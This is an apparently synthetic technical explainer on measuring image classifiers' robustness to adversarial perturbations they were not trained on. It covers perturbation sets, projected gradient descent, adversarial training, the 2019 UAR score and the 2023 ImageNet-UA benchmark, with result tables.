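# Evaluating robustness to perturbations a model was not trained for, and comparing it with defences that model the perturbations directly

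## Perturbation sets, attack families and what a defence is allowed to know

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually build a defence against one precisely specified kind of alteration and then test it against that same kind. Outside the laboratory, the defender rarely gets to choose how inputs are altered, so it also matters how well the model handles alterations it was not trained on.

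Training a model to resist one attack can also help against others, though by much less. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019; rewritten in 2023 around a new set of attacks) compares an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used fifty-layer image classifier, with one trained to resist small changes to pixel values. The training raised accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 0.0% to 38.9% under an attack that made such changes, from 4.4% to 11.8% under one that warped the photographs like a rubber sheet, and from 0.1% to 15.6% under simulated snow, with the flakes tuned to mislead the network. It lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.1% to 54.5%. The result for the pixel attack makes the training look slightly better than it should, because that attack was only half as strong in the test as in training.

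Whether 11.8% counts as a failure of the defence depends on what its builders could have known about warping.

### Perturbation sets and distortion size

For each input x, the perturbation set S(x) contains every changed version of x that an attacker or the environment may present. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, informally describe it as the examples that count as equivalent to x, so a correct classifier should give them all the same label. Many authors call this set the threat model. It covers changes made after training and excludes poisoning, which is tampering with the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a defence against poisoning need not protect against changes made after training, or vice versa.

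The commonest perturbation sets are balls around the original image:

S(x) = { x + δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

Here δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, and ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of that list, measured by one of the Lp norms. The distortion size, ε, is the limit on the attack's strength. For example, an attack on a four-pixel image with brightness from 0 to 255 might change the first pixel by +3 and the second by −4.

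- The L∞ norm is the largest single change, here 4.
- The L2 norm is the straight-line length, √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 3 + 4 = 7.

Most papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so they often write limits as fractions such as 8/255. Under this limit, no pixel value may change by more than 8 of the original 255 steps.

The choice of norm matters more than the small example suggests. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Defences on this dataset commonly use an L2 ball of radius 0.5, which overlaps with the L∞ ball of radius 8/255, but neither ball contains the other. Changing every value by 8/255 stays within the L∞ ball, but the change has an L2 norm of about 1.74, far outside the L2 ball. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 ball but is about sixteen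 times the L∞ limit.

Warping fits neither ball well. Shift a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel and some values jump across the whole brightness range, though a person would hardly notice. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". Attacks of other kinds therefore need sets of their own. Kaufmann and colleagues write them as

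S(x) = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

where A is a function that draws the snow or bends the image, and δ now controls the flakes or the bending instead of the pixels. An attack family is a group of attacks that change the input by one such mechanism. Each family still has a distortion size, but the units differ: an ε of 0.1 for snow and an ε of 0.1 for pixel noise have nothing to do with each other. Anyone who averages over families has to decide which strengths count as comparable, and the norm gives no help with that.

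### Attacks, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the attack. Ideally, an input would count as correct only if the model classified every member of S(x) correctly. Testers can't check every member, so they search for one that the model gets wrong. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use separate notation for the ideal attack, which returns the worst input in the set, and the attack procedure, which returns the worst input it finds. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and a weak search makes any defence look better.

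The standard search is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of both testing and training. It starts from a random point in the ball, works out for each pixel value whether raising it would raise the model's loss (a number that is large when the model is wrong), and moves every value a small step in the harmful direction. If a step leaves the ball, the search pulls the image back to the nearest allowed point. In symbols, with step size α and Π for the pulling back,

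xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where L is the loss, θ the model's weights and y the correct label. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the limit is 8 and the step is 2. The random start might put it at 103. If brighter is worse for the model, the next steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection cuts the last back to 108. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of full size ε and stops.

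A search of this kind can get stuck on a local maximum. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers concluded that an attacker relying on gradients is unlikely to do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

Adversarial training feeds these attacks back into learning. Mądry and colleagues state it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

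min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the worst version of each image that the attack has found against the current weights. If the resulting loss is close to zero, no perturbation in S fools the model, whatever search method the attacker uses. This guarantee is strong but covers only S. When S is a ball of pixel changes, the formula does not account for warping, and Mądry and colleagues left broader notions of visual similarity to later work. *Learning to Verify* (2026) still lists this limitation, noting that protection may weaken when the test attack differs from the one used in training.

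### Three meanings of "unseen"

Authors use "unseen" for a new input under a known attack, a known attack at greater strength, and a new attack family. One network can illustrate all three. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against L∞ changes of up to 8/255, then measured the following on test images.

| Test | Images still classified correctly |
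|---|---|
| No attack | 82.83% |
| The attack used in training | 47.47% |
| The same attack, limit raised to 12/255 | 28.09% |
| The attack used in training, plus a warping attack | 4.38% |
| The attack used in training, plus a recolouring attack | 47.47% |

The second row covers new images perturbed by an attack seen in training. As with any learning method, the question is whether performance on the training sample carries over to new data.

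When an attack differs from those used in training only in being stronger, the defender knows the type of perturbation but not its size. The obvious remedy is to train at a larger distortion size, but this lowers accuracy on clean photographs. In Kaufmann and colleagues' results for L2 training, a ResNet-50's clean accuracy falls from 69.1% to 62.8% to 56.1% as the training limit rises from 1 to 3 to 5. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) tries to reduce this loss by training one network over a range of limits and specifying which one it should assume. On CIFAR-10, when the assumed limit was held fixed and the real one differed, the network still outperformed models trained separately for the assumed limit.

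The change from one attack family to another can't be adjusted by degree the way attack strength can. The fall to 4.38% under warping is much steeper than the fall from a 50% increase in pixel strength. Yet recolouring caused no fall, because every image that withstood the pixel attack also withstood the colour shift. Since a new family can add little difficulty, the number of unseen families a defence has faced is weak evidence unless we know which ones they were.

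Robustness to one attack can also fail to carry over to another in malware detection. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that training on the MalGuise attack gave no protection against projected gradient descent, and that training on projected gradient descent did not consistently help against MalGuise. Raising the perturbation limit in training from 2/255 to 8/255 did not reliably help either. The paper concludes that robustness is a property of a model paired with a specific threat, and the image results suggest the same.

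### Random and worst-case perturbations

Snow can fall at random, or an attacker can place every flake. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give the two cases separate formulas. Corruption robustness is an average over a collection C of corruptions such as blur, fog and snow,

E over c in C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

and adversarial robustness is a minimum over small additive changes,

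min over ‖δ‖ₚ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

where f is the classifier and b a small limit. Read literally, the second formula picks one δ for all images at once. Most work follows Mądry and colleagues in letting the attacker choose afresh for each image, which is harder on the model.

Over the same perturbation set, a model's accuracy under random draws is never lower than its worst-case accuracy, and it can be far higher. If one snow pattern in a hundred fools the model on a given photograph, the model is right 99% of the time under random snow, but an attacker who can find that pattern beats it every time. Kaufmann and colleagues found that their snow, fog and other effects did moderate damage without optimisation, much like ordinary image corruptions, but that accuracy dropped sharply with optimisation. A claim that a model is "robust to snow" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing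 whether the snow was random or chosen by an attacker. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) combines both kinds in one test with 23 types of perturbation, ranging from none through L1, L2 and L∞ attacks to common corruptions. A single average over such a mixture would hide the difference between random and worst-case performance.

### Foreseen and unforeseen adversaries

Dai and colleagues formally define "unforeseen" by comparing two perturbation sets. The source set S is available in training, and the attacker uses the target set T in the test. The adversary is foreseen if T(x) lies inside S(x) for almost every input, and unforeseen if T(x) strictly contains S(x).

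The point of the definition lies in what can be inferred from training. Write L_S(f) for the expected worst-case loss of model f over S, and L_T(f) for the same over T. With a foreseen adversary L_T can never exceed L_S, so a model that does well against everything in S must do at least as well against T. With an unforeseen adversary L_T is at least as large as L_S, and nothing in the definition limits how much larger. If L̂_S is the loss actually measured on the training sample, the whole shortfall splits in two:

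L_T − L̂_S = (L_T − L_S) + (L_S − L̂_S)

The second bracket measures how much worse the model does on new images under the known attack. The first measures how much worse it does when the perturbation set is enlarged, and the same paper derives an upper bound for this term. The first bracket covers both stronger attacks and new attack families, without separating them.

Common usage of "unforeseen" is looser. The first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used it for attacks not encountered during training, and many later papers do the same. Under that usage, an unforeseen attack can be weaker than the one used in training, or lie mostly inside the perturbation set used in training. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) is a mild example. Its defence was not trained on the two unforeseen attacks, but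 it works by assigning each to one of two groups, bounded pixel changes or physically realisable attacks, and it had trained on an attack from each group.

The strict definition has the opposite problem, because it excludes the most common experiment. When researchers train a model on pixel changes and test it on snow, the snowy images do not include all the pixel-noise images, so T neither lies inside S nor contains it. The same is true of the two overlapping balls on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on the union, counting an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under both the training attack and the new one, which is why the warping row in the table above says "plus". Kaufmann and colleagues score each attack alone. The two kinds of figure are not interchangeable, because accuracy on the union cannot be higher than accuracy on either attack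 alone.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) allows for partial overlap by comparing lists of attacks. The learner has full knowledge if its list matches the test list, partial knowledge if the lists share some members, and no knowledge if they share none. This covers more experiments, but lists are cruder than sets. If one list contains only L2 attacks of radius exactly 0.50 and the other only L2 attacks of radius 0.51, then on a literal reading they share nothing, although the perturbations are almost the same. The benchmark handles such cases with a separate measure of how smoothly accuracy changes with attack strength.

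### A ladder of knowledge

What a defender knows comes in degrees, and five rungs are enough to place most defences.

| What the defender has | Example | Kind of defence |
|---|---|---|
| The exact attack | The warping procedure and the strength of the test | Known-model |
| A parametric family | All rotations and shifts within stated limits | Known-model |
| Examples of the perturbation | The same scenes photographed under different lighting | Known-model |
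| A general bound | No change beyond a given perceptual distance | Partial-knowledge |
| Nothing | Ordinary training data | Partial-knowledge, at its limit |

A known-model defence uses an explicit or learned description of the perturbations it is meant to resist, either for training or to prove guarantees. A partial-knowledge defence is developed without access to the test attacks and relies on some weaker assumption. Testing such a defence requires held-out attacks, which are used only in the final measurement and never in training or tuning.

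Adversarial training is on the top rung when training and test use the same attack, as are methods that train on several known attacks at once. The third rung is less obvious because the perturbation has no explicit definition. Wong and Kolter collect pairs of clean and perturbed images and train a generator g to turn one into the other, with a hidden code z controlling the change. The learned set is { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }, and adversarial training can search it as it would search a norm ball. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also learns a model of the change, which maps images from domain A to domain B, and uses it to train the classifier. Such a defence may be built with a lot of information about the test perturbation even if it uses no test images.

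*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) has a comparable theoretical ordering. In the first setting, the perturbations are explicitly specified. In the second, the learner can query an attack oracle without having a description of the perturbations. In the third, the test examples are arbitrary.

Defences are hard to classify cleanly as having partial or no knowledge of the test attacks. Perceptual adversarial training limits changes by a distance computed from a neural network's internal features, and Dai and colleagues class it as partial knowledge because its usual test attacks were not used in training. Their leaderboard lists it as having seen 11.6% of the test attacks, which works out as 21 of 181: the twenty strengths of the perceptual attack and the unaltered image. The 2022 paper on unforeseen attacks observes that this perceptual set already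 contains a large portion of the pixel, colour and warping attacks used to test the defence, and a count by name misses all of these. Almost no defence fits the no-knowledge category. The only one Dai and colleagues place there adds random, non-adversarial perturbations to ordinary training and penalises the network for reacting to them, and even this assumes that nearby images share a label.

Suppose a known-model defence scores 60% and a partial-knowledge defence scores 40%. The first was designed using the perturbations in the test and the second was designed without them, so the gap may come from a better method or merely from better information about the test. Separating these explanations requires testing both defences against the same attacks at the same strengths, and recording what information about the perturbations was used to design each one.

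## The 2019 UAR score, which divides by the accuracy of a model trained on the attack

The Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) score, which Kang and colleagues announced in August 2019, is one way to compare informed and uninformed defences. It divides a model's accuracy under an attack it was not trained on by the accuracy of models trained on that attack. According to Kang and colleagues, a score near 100 means the defence does about as well as one trained on the attack.

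The score grew out of a study the same team had published three months earlier on transfer, the extent to which training against one kind of change protects against others. It found that robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another, and that the result depends on the strength of the test attacks. For example, as L∞ training gets stronger, a network's accuracy under both L∞ and L1 attacks rises at first. Beyond a certain strength, the L1 accuracy falls while the L∞ accuracy stays about the same, so a test at one strength would show only part of the pattern.

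The 2019 paper applied UAR to single attacks. A June 2020 revision added an average over six attacks and a study of 48 models. Most of the figures below come from that revision.

### Five attacks beyond pixel noise

Kang and colleagues found few ready-made attacks outside the Lp norms. Some relied on image generators that were unstable or could handle only simple pictures, and others needed physical objects such as altered eyeglass frames. They wrote four new attacks and adapted a fifth, Elastic, for large images.

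- JPEG works on the image in compressed form. It converts small patches into frequency coefficients, looks for the worst change to those coefficients within an L∞ limit, and converts the result back into pixels.
- Fog uses an algorithm that normally draws random fog, and optimises the algorithm's parameters against the network.
- Snow covers small, randomly placed regions with flakes and tunes their intensity and direction.
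- Gabor lays patterned noise over the image and tunes properties such as its orientation.
- Elastic warps the image. Each pixel takes its value from a nearby point, and a smoothed map of shifts determines which point.

All five are differentiable, so a gradient search can look for the worst version directly. For snow, the search made the flakes fainter, yet they caused more errors than heavy random snowfall.

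Each attack is designed to make the model predict one particular wrong label. An ideal attack that accepted any wrong label would reduce accuracy at least as much, so the accuracies in the study tend to overstate robustness.

### From ATA to UAR

The denominator of the score is computed from Adversarial Training Accuracy, or ATA. For an attack A at distortion size ε, ATA(A, ε) is the best test accuracy under that attack that adversarial training against A achieves. The training size may differ from ε, because training at another size sometimes works better. To find the ATA for snow of size 2, the researchers train several networks against snow of various sizes, attack each with snow of size 2, and keep the highest accuracy.

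UAR then compares the model being judged with these specialists at six sizes:

UAR(A) = 100 × [ Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆) ] / [ ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆) ]

where Acc(A, ε) is the judged model's accuracy under attack A at size ε. Here is an invented model facing two attacks, with all figures in per cent:

| | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1, ATA | 84 | 80 | 72 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 371 |
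| Attack 1, model | 80 | 70 | 52 | 35 | 18 | 8 | 263 |
| Attack 2, ATA | 80 | 66 | 50 | 36 | 25 | 15 | 272 |
| Attack 2, model | 60 | 45 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 5 | 168 |

For attack 1, UAR is 100 × 263/371 = 70.9. For attack 2 it is 100 × 168/272 = 61.8.

The model's mean accuracy is 43.8% under attack 1 and 28.0% under attack 2, a gap of 15.8 points, while the gap in UAR is only 9.1. Attack 2 is harder for all networks, including those trained on it, and UAR adjusts for this by dividing by the accuracy of a network trained on the attack. Even after this adjustment, the model does worse on attack 2. The two gaps are in different units, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of difficulty.

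A high UAR also doesn't mean high accuracy. If the specialists average 25% accuracy under a very strong attack and the model averages 20%, the model scores 80 while misclassifying four in five images.

### Choosing the six distortion sizes

Kang and colleagues show how testing a narrow range of sizes can mislead. They used Elastic, a warping attack, on a ResNet-50 trained against strong L2 changes. The network appears to defend well at small sizes, but its accuracy collapses at large ones, which shows that L2 training has not carried over. A tester who tried only mild warping would have reported good transfer.

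The invented model's score also depends on which attack sizes are used. For attack 1, it would be 100 × 150/164, or 91.5, on the two smallest sizes alone and 100 × 26/75, or 34.7, on the two largest. A paper could report either figure as the same model's robustness to attack 1.

To avoid this, the researchers set a lower and an upper limit on the size of each attack. The lower limit is the largest size at which a specialist is still almost as accurate as an ordinary network is on clean images. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this means within 3 points of about 87%. Weaker attacks would mostly measure clean accuracy. The upper limit is the smallest size that either pushes a specialist's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people.

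The calibration uses specialists instead of undefended networks because an attack with a large distortion limit uses all of it only against a strong defence. Kang and colleagues show this with pictures of an espresso maker that become more distorted as the defence under attack gets stronger. Judging a large limit only by images that fool an undefended network would make it seem milder than it is.

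The upper limit allows changes that anyone can see. By contrast, most later work on unforeseen attacks concentrates on imperceptible changes, as Dai and colleagues observed in their 2024 position paper.

Within these limits, the researchers choose six sizes per attack by matching each attack to L∞. They compute the ATA at sizes that double from the minimum to the maximum, then choose the six whose ATA values have the smallest total absolute difference from the six values for L∞. For Gabor, doubling from 6.25 to 3,200 gives ten candidates, or 210 possible sets of six. Kang, Sun and colleagues give the results for each attack on ImageNet-100 in their code release, *advex-uar*, and six of them are below.

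| Attack | Chosen sizes | ATA at those sizes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1, 12.9 |
| Gabor | 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800, 1600 | 84.0, 79.8, 79.8, 66.2, 44.7, 14.6 |
| Elastic | 0.25, 0.5, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0, 22.5 |
| Snow | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 2, 4, 8 | 84.0, 81.1, 77.7, 65.6, 59.5, 41.2 |
| Fog | 128, 256, 512, 2048, 4096, 8192 | 85.8, 83.8, 79.0, 68.4, 67.9, 64.7 |
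| JPEG | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 | 85.0, 83.2, 79.3, 72.8, 34.8, 1.1 |

The ATA column puts these sizes on a common scale of difficulty. Gabor's six values are close to those of L∞, differing by 13.5 points in total. For Fog the total difference is 86.8 points, nearly all of it at the two largest sizes. A model trained on Fog still classifies 64.7% of images correctly at the largest size, so the need to keep images legible to people, rather than the 25% rule, presumably limited that size.

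The denominator partly corrects for this mismatch. A model with a mean accuracy of 30% would score 49 on Gabor but 40 on Fog, because models trained on Fog resist it better than models trained on Gabor resist Gabor.

The formula adds the accuracies across attack sizes before dividing, which keeps near-zero accuracies from distorting the score. At the largest JPEG size, for example, the best model trained on the attack reaches only 1.1% accuracy. A model that reached 2.2% would score 200 on that size alone, although both accuracies are close to useless. In the sum, the extra 1.1 points add only 0.3 to its score.

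The drawback is that the score depends mostly on the easy sizes. A model that matched the L∞ specialists at the three smallest sizes and got every image wrong at the three largest would still score 67.

### The study of 48 models

To summarise a defence in one number, Kang and colleagues average its UAR over six attacks and call the result mUAR:

mUAR = [ UAR(L1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor) ] / 6

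They ask others not to train on these six attacks, but allow training on L∞ and L2. The six are held-out attacks if everyone complies.

The researchers then trained 48 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, covering eight attacks (the six above plus L∞ and L2) at six sizes each. Sizes are on a scale of 0 to 255. The main results concern the L∞ and L2 networks.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR on L∞ | UAR on L2 | mUAR |
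|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, size 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, size 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 1200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, size 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, size 4800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Adversarial training of either kind helps a great deal against attacks not used in training. A normally trained network scores 14.0 on the six held-out attacks, and every adversarially trained network in the table scores more than twice that. But the best of them, at 50.7, gets only about half the accuracy of models trained on each attack.

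Stronger L∞ training raises the L∞ score but lowers the others. When the attack size used in training increases from 4 to 16, UAR on L∞ rises by 17.0 points, while mUAR falls by 4.8 and clean accuracy by 9.4. A developer who tested only against L∞, as most did at the time, would have chosen size 16 and had worse protection against other attacks. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks fit the L∞ attack too closely.

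With L2 training, this fall appears only at the largest size, and it is slight. The L2 network trained at size 2400 scores 79.6 on L∞, an attack it was not trained on, and has higher clean accuracy than the L∞ network trained at size 16. The researchers offer this L2 network as the baseline to beat.

L2 training's lead over L∞ training depends a little on how one chooses the training size. With the best size for each method, L2 has an mUAR of 50.7 and L∞ has 42.3, a gap of 8.4 points. But finding those sizes requires looking at the held-out attacks, which a developer following the rules couldn't do. Choosing each network by its score on the attack it trained on gives 50.7 for L2 and 37.5 for L∞, which widens the gap to 13.2 points.

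The six attacks may also not be equally unforeseen. L1 measures pixel changes just as L2 and L∞ do, and Kang and colleagues had reported that tests with different Lp norms give very similar information. If the best L2 network scored, say, 80 on L1, its average would fall from 50.7 over all six attacks to 44.8 over the other five. Elastic and Fog are better tests of generalisation, because in the 2019 version of the paper their scores had low correlation with the Lp scores and with each other.

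Random corruptions would have provided variety with less computation, since they need no search. The same version tried 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and the results sometimes contradicted those from adversarial attacks. Stronger training against adversarial JPEG made networks better at resisting adversarial JPEG but worse at handling ordinary JPEG compression, though they still handled it better than networks with normal training. On random fog, brightness and contrast, almost every network with adversarial training did worse than an undefended one. The researchers explain the JPEG result by arguing that random corruptions are so much easier than adversarial ones that the gain in robustness doesn't make up for the loss of clean accuracy.

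### Training on two attacks at once

Training on one attack may not protect against another, so Kang and colleagues also tried training on two at once, pairing L∞ with each of L2, L1 and Elastic. At each training step, they attacked the image both ways and updated the network on whichever version gave the larger loss.

Training on both L∞ and L2 worked tolerably. It transferred slightly better to L1 than training on L2 alone, and was no worse against the other attacks. The other two pairs did badly. Except at small L1 sizes, a network trained on both L∞ and L1 was worse than networks trained on either attack separately. No network trained on both L∞ and Elastic matched the Elastic score of a network trained only on moderate Elastic distortions.

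The failure was overfitting, meaning that the networks learned the training images without learning to handle new ones. The attacks were L∞ at size 8 and Elastic at size 4, with the strength of each drawn at random up to those limits. A network trained only on L∞ correctly classified 81% of attacked training images and 74% of new ones. A network trained only on Elastic classified 88% and 76%. Training on both attacks raised accuracy on the training images to about 90% for each, but accuracy on new images was 35% under L∞ and 74% under Elastic. A second run, differing only in its random seed, gave 47% and 44% on new images. A larger network, ResNet-101, did only a few points better.

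At small sizes, joint training on the same pairs succeeded, with accuracies only slightly below those of single-attack training. In these experiments it failed at larger sizes, where protection mattered most. Even when joint training works, the researchers saw no clear reason to expect it to protect against a third attack that differs from both.

These results also affect how to read mUAR. A developer who knew all six attacks but had to build one network for them would face the same difficulty and would probably score well below 100, because the denominator uses separate networks trained on each attack. Even within one attack, the best of these networks can change with the attack's size. The highest score that any L∞ network in the table reached on L∞ was 89.1, and the highest for an L2 network on L2 was 88.5. A more realistic ceiling for one network is therefore nearer 90 on a single attack,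 and unknown for all six together.

### How much depends on the specialists

UAR compares an uninformed defence with informed ones on the same attacks at the same sizes, which few other measures do. However, the score depends on how well adversarial training works against each attack. If it works poorly against one, the ATA for that attack is low and every other defence looks good. In the invented example, if the ATA values for attack 2 were a quarter lower, the model's score would rise from 61.8 to 82.4 with no change in its own accuracy, and attack 2 would look like the one the model handles better.

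The score can also exceed 100, because a new defence can beat the old specialists. Kang and colleagues compute ATA with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 and a smaller ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, and recommend keeping those values when judging other architectures so that scores from different papers are comparable. But the score then reflects the network's size and design, and any training methods from after 2019, as well as the defence. A score of 105 might mean that the defence generalises remarkably well, or only that specialists trained in the same way would now do better too. Recomputing ATA with the newer network and methods would show which explanation is right, but it would make older scores out of date.

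It would also take a lot of computation. The researchers trained each ImageNet-100 network for 90 passes through the data on a machine with eight graphics processors. Adding a new attack to the benchmark requires training a separate model on that attack at every doubling of the distortion size, which for Gabor meant ten models. Once the ATA values exist, judging a new defence requires no training and only six test runs per attack, or 36 for mUAR.

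The attack search is another source of error. Using 50 steps instead of 200, or changing the random seed, made little difference to the results. But Kang and colleagues cite a case in which an L∞-trained network seemed robust to L2 attacks until someone ran the search for a million steps. If such cases are common, real transfer is even weaker than the study found. Dividing by ATA corrects for a weak search only when the search is equally weak against the models trained on the attack.

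Later researchers have often used the attacks without the score. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) tests CIFAR-10 networks on Elastic at size 0.5 and JPEG at size 0.125, among other attacks, and reports the plain mean accuracy over the unseen ones. Its "union mean" is also an average over all attacks, not the share of images that survive every attack. At these sizes, the third of six in Kang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 calibration, models trained on the attack reach 72.1% under Elastic and 83.1% under JPEG. An accuracy of 60% would therefore be a better result on Elastic than on JPEG, but a plain mean counts the two equally. Kaufmann and colleagues also chose plain accuracy when they rewrote the benchmark in 2023.

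## The 2023 ImageNet-UA benchmark, which reports plain accuracy on eight unseen attacks

The 2023 rewrite dropped the specialists and the UAR score that relied on them. Kaufmann and colleagues measure a model's accuracy under eight attacks it was not trained on, and average the results. They also wrote many more attacks and moved the main test from 100 classes to the full 1,000 in ImageNet. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2023) presents the same benchmark, ImageNet-UA, under another title.

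Because of this change, adding an attack no longer requires training a series of networks against it, and scoring a model takes eight test runs instead of 36.

### Eight attacks for the test, eleven for development

The benchmark's code contains nineteen attacks. Each uses projected gradient descent to adjust the hidden variables of an image effect. The Wood attack, for example, covers the image with rings like the grain of a plank, drawn using the wave sin(√(x² + y²)), where x and y are coordinates on the image. The hidden variables feed into the wave, so the attack can reshape the rings to raise the model's loss.

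Eight core attacks make up the test. JPEG, Gabor, Snow and Elastic return from 2019 with some changes, and four are new:

- Wood, described above.
- Glitch greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
- Kaleidoscope scatters randomly coloured polygons over the image, then tunes the colour inside them and the brightness of their borders.
- Pixel divides the image into blocks and tunes how far each block fades into its average colour.

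The other eleven are development attacks, which builders may use to tune a defence. They now include Fog, which was part of the 2019 test. The 2023 benchmark drops L1, the held-out attack that most resembled ordinary training attacks.

Some development attacks resemble core ones. Whirlpool moves pixels around, as Elastic does, and Polkadot covers the image with coloured circles where Kaleidoscope uses polygons. The rules allow builders to tune a defence on Whirlpool and Polkadot, so although the eight core attacks are held out, a defence can be tuned on attacks similar to some of them.

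### What attackers and defenders may do

Attackers get white-box access, meaning they can see the model's weights and compute its gradients. Defenders must allow this, because earlier defences that hid their gradients only looked robust. Defenders must not use the core attacks when building the defence.

Accuracy is much lower when the attacker has white-box access. ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, a small modern image classifier, averages 12.2% on the core attacks when the attacker uses the model's gradients to search for them. It averages between 65% and 68% on images built to fool three other networks, and 74.7% when the same effects are applied at random settings.

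An attack is a fair test only if the image still matches its label. Kaufmann and colleagues checked this by asking paid raters to choose the right label from a list, with the option of marking an image as too corrupted. Four raters judged each image, and their majority choice was correct for 95.4% of clean images and at least 90% of images under seven of the eight attacks. Under the eighth, Glitch, it was correct for 80.2%, with 16.0% of images marked as corrupted or ambiguous. The paper gives the average over the attacks as 91.2%, though the eight figures it lists average 90.8%.

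Either way, people do far better than any model in the benchmark. But they chose from a short list of options within a 200-class subset, while the models choose among 1,000 classes, so the accuracies are not directly comparable. The Glitch result also means that some of a model's errors under that attack are ones a person would make.

### The UA2 formula

Kaufmann and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as an average over attacks as well as over images:

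E over (x, y) ~ D and A ~ 𝒜 of [ min over x′ ∈ S_A(x) of 1{ f(x′) = y } ]

Here D is the distribution of labelled images, 𝒜 a distribution of attacks, and S_A(x) the perturbation set of attack A. The bracket is 1 if the model f classifies every image in S_A(x) correctly and 0 otherwise. The attack is drawn at random from 𝒜, and the attacker then picks the worst image in its perturbation set.

To compute this, the researchers replace 𝒜 with the eight core attacks at equal weight. The result is Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, or UA2:

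UA2 = (1/8) · Σ Acc(A, ε_A, f)

where Acc is robust accuracy under attack A at its chosen distortion size ε_A. There are low, medium and high sizes for each attack, and "UA2" without a suffix means medium.

For example, a ResNet-50 trained against L2 changes gets 39.7% accuracy under JPEG, 11.9% under Elastic, 19.4% under Wood, 12.2% under Glitch, 0.3% under Kaleidoscope, 9.7% under Pixel, 15.4% under Snow and 2.5% under Gabor. Its UA2 is the mean of these, 13.9%.

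Using one size per attack brings back a problem that the six sizes used in 2019 were meant to solve. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* found that strong adversarial training lowers accuracy under weak attacks, while weak training fails against strong ones. A ranking at medium strength may therefore change at low or high strength. Kaufmann and colleagues report all three strengths but use the medium score as their headline result. Dai and colleagues noted in their 2024 position paper that the benchmark was also limited to eight attacks at three strengths to reduce computation.

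### Results on ImageNet

The L∞ column below gives accuracy under projected gradient descent that can change each pixel value by up to 4/255. The numbers in brackets are the limits on pixel changes used in training.

| Model | Clean (%) | L∞ (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training (8/255) | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training (5) | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
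| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ training (4/255) | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base, L∞ training (4/255) | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

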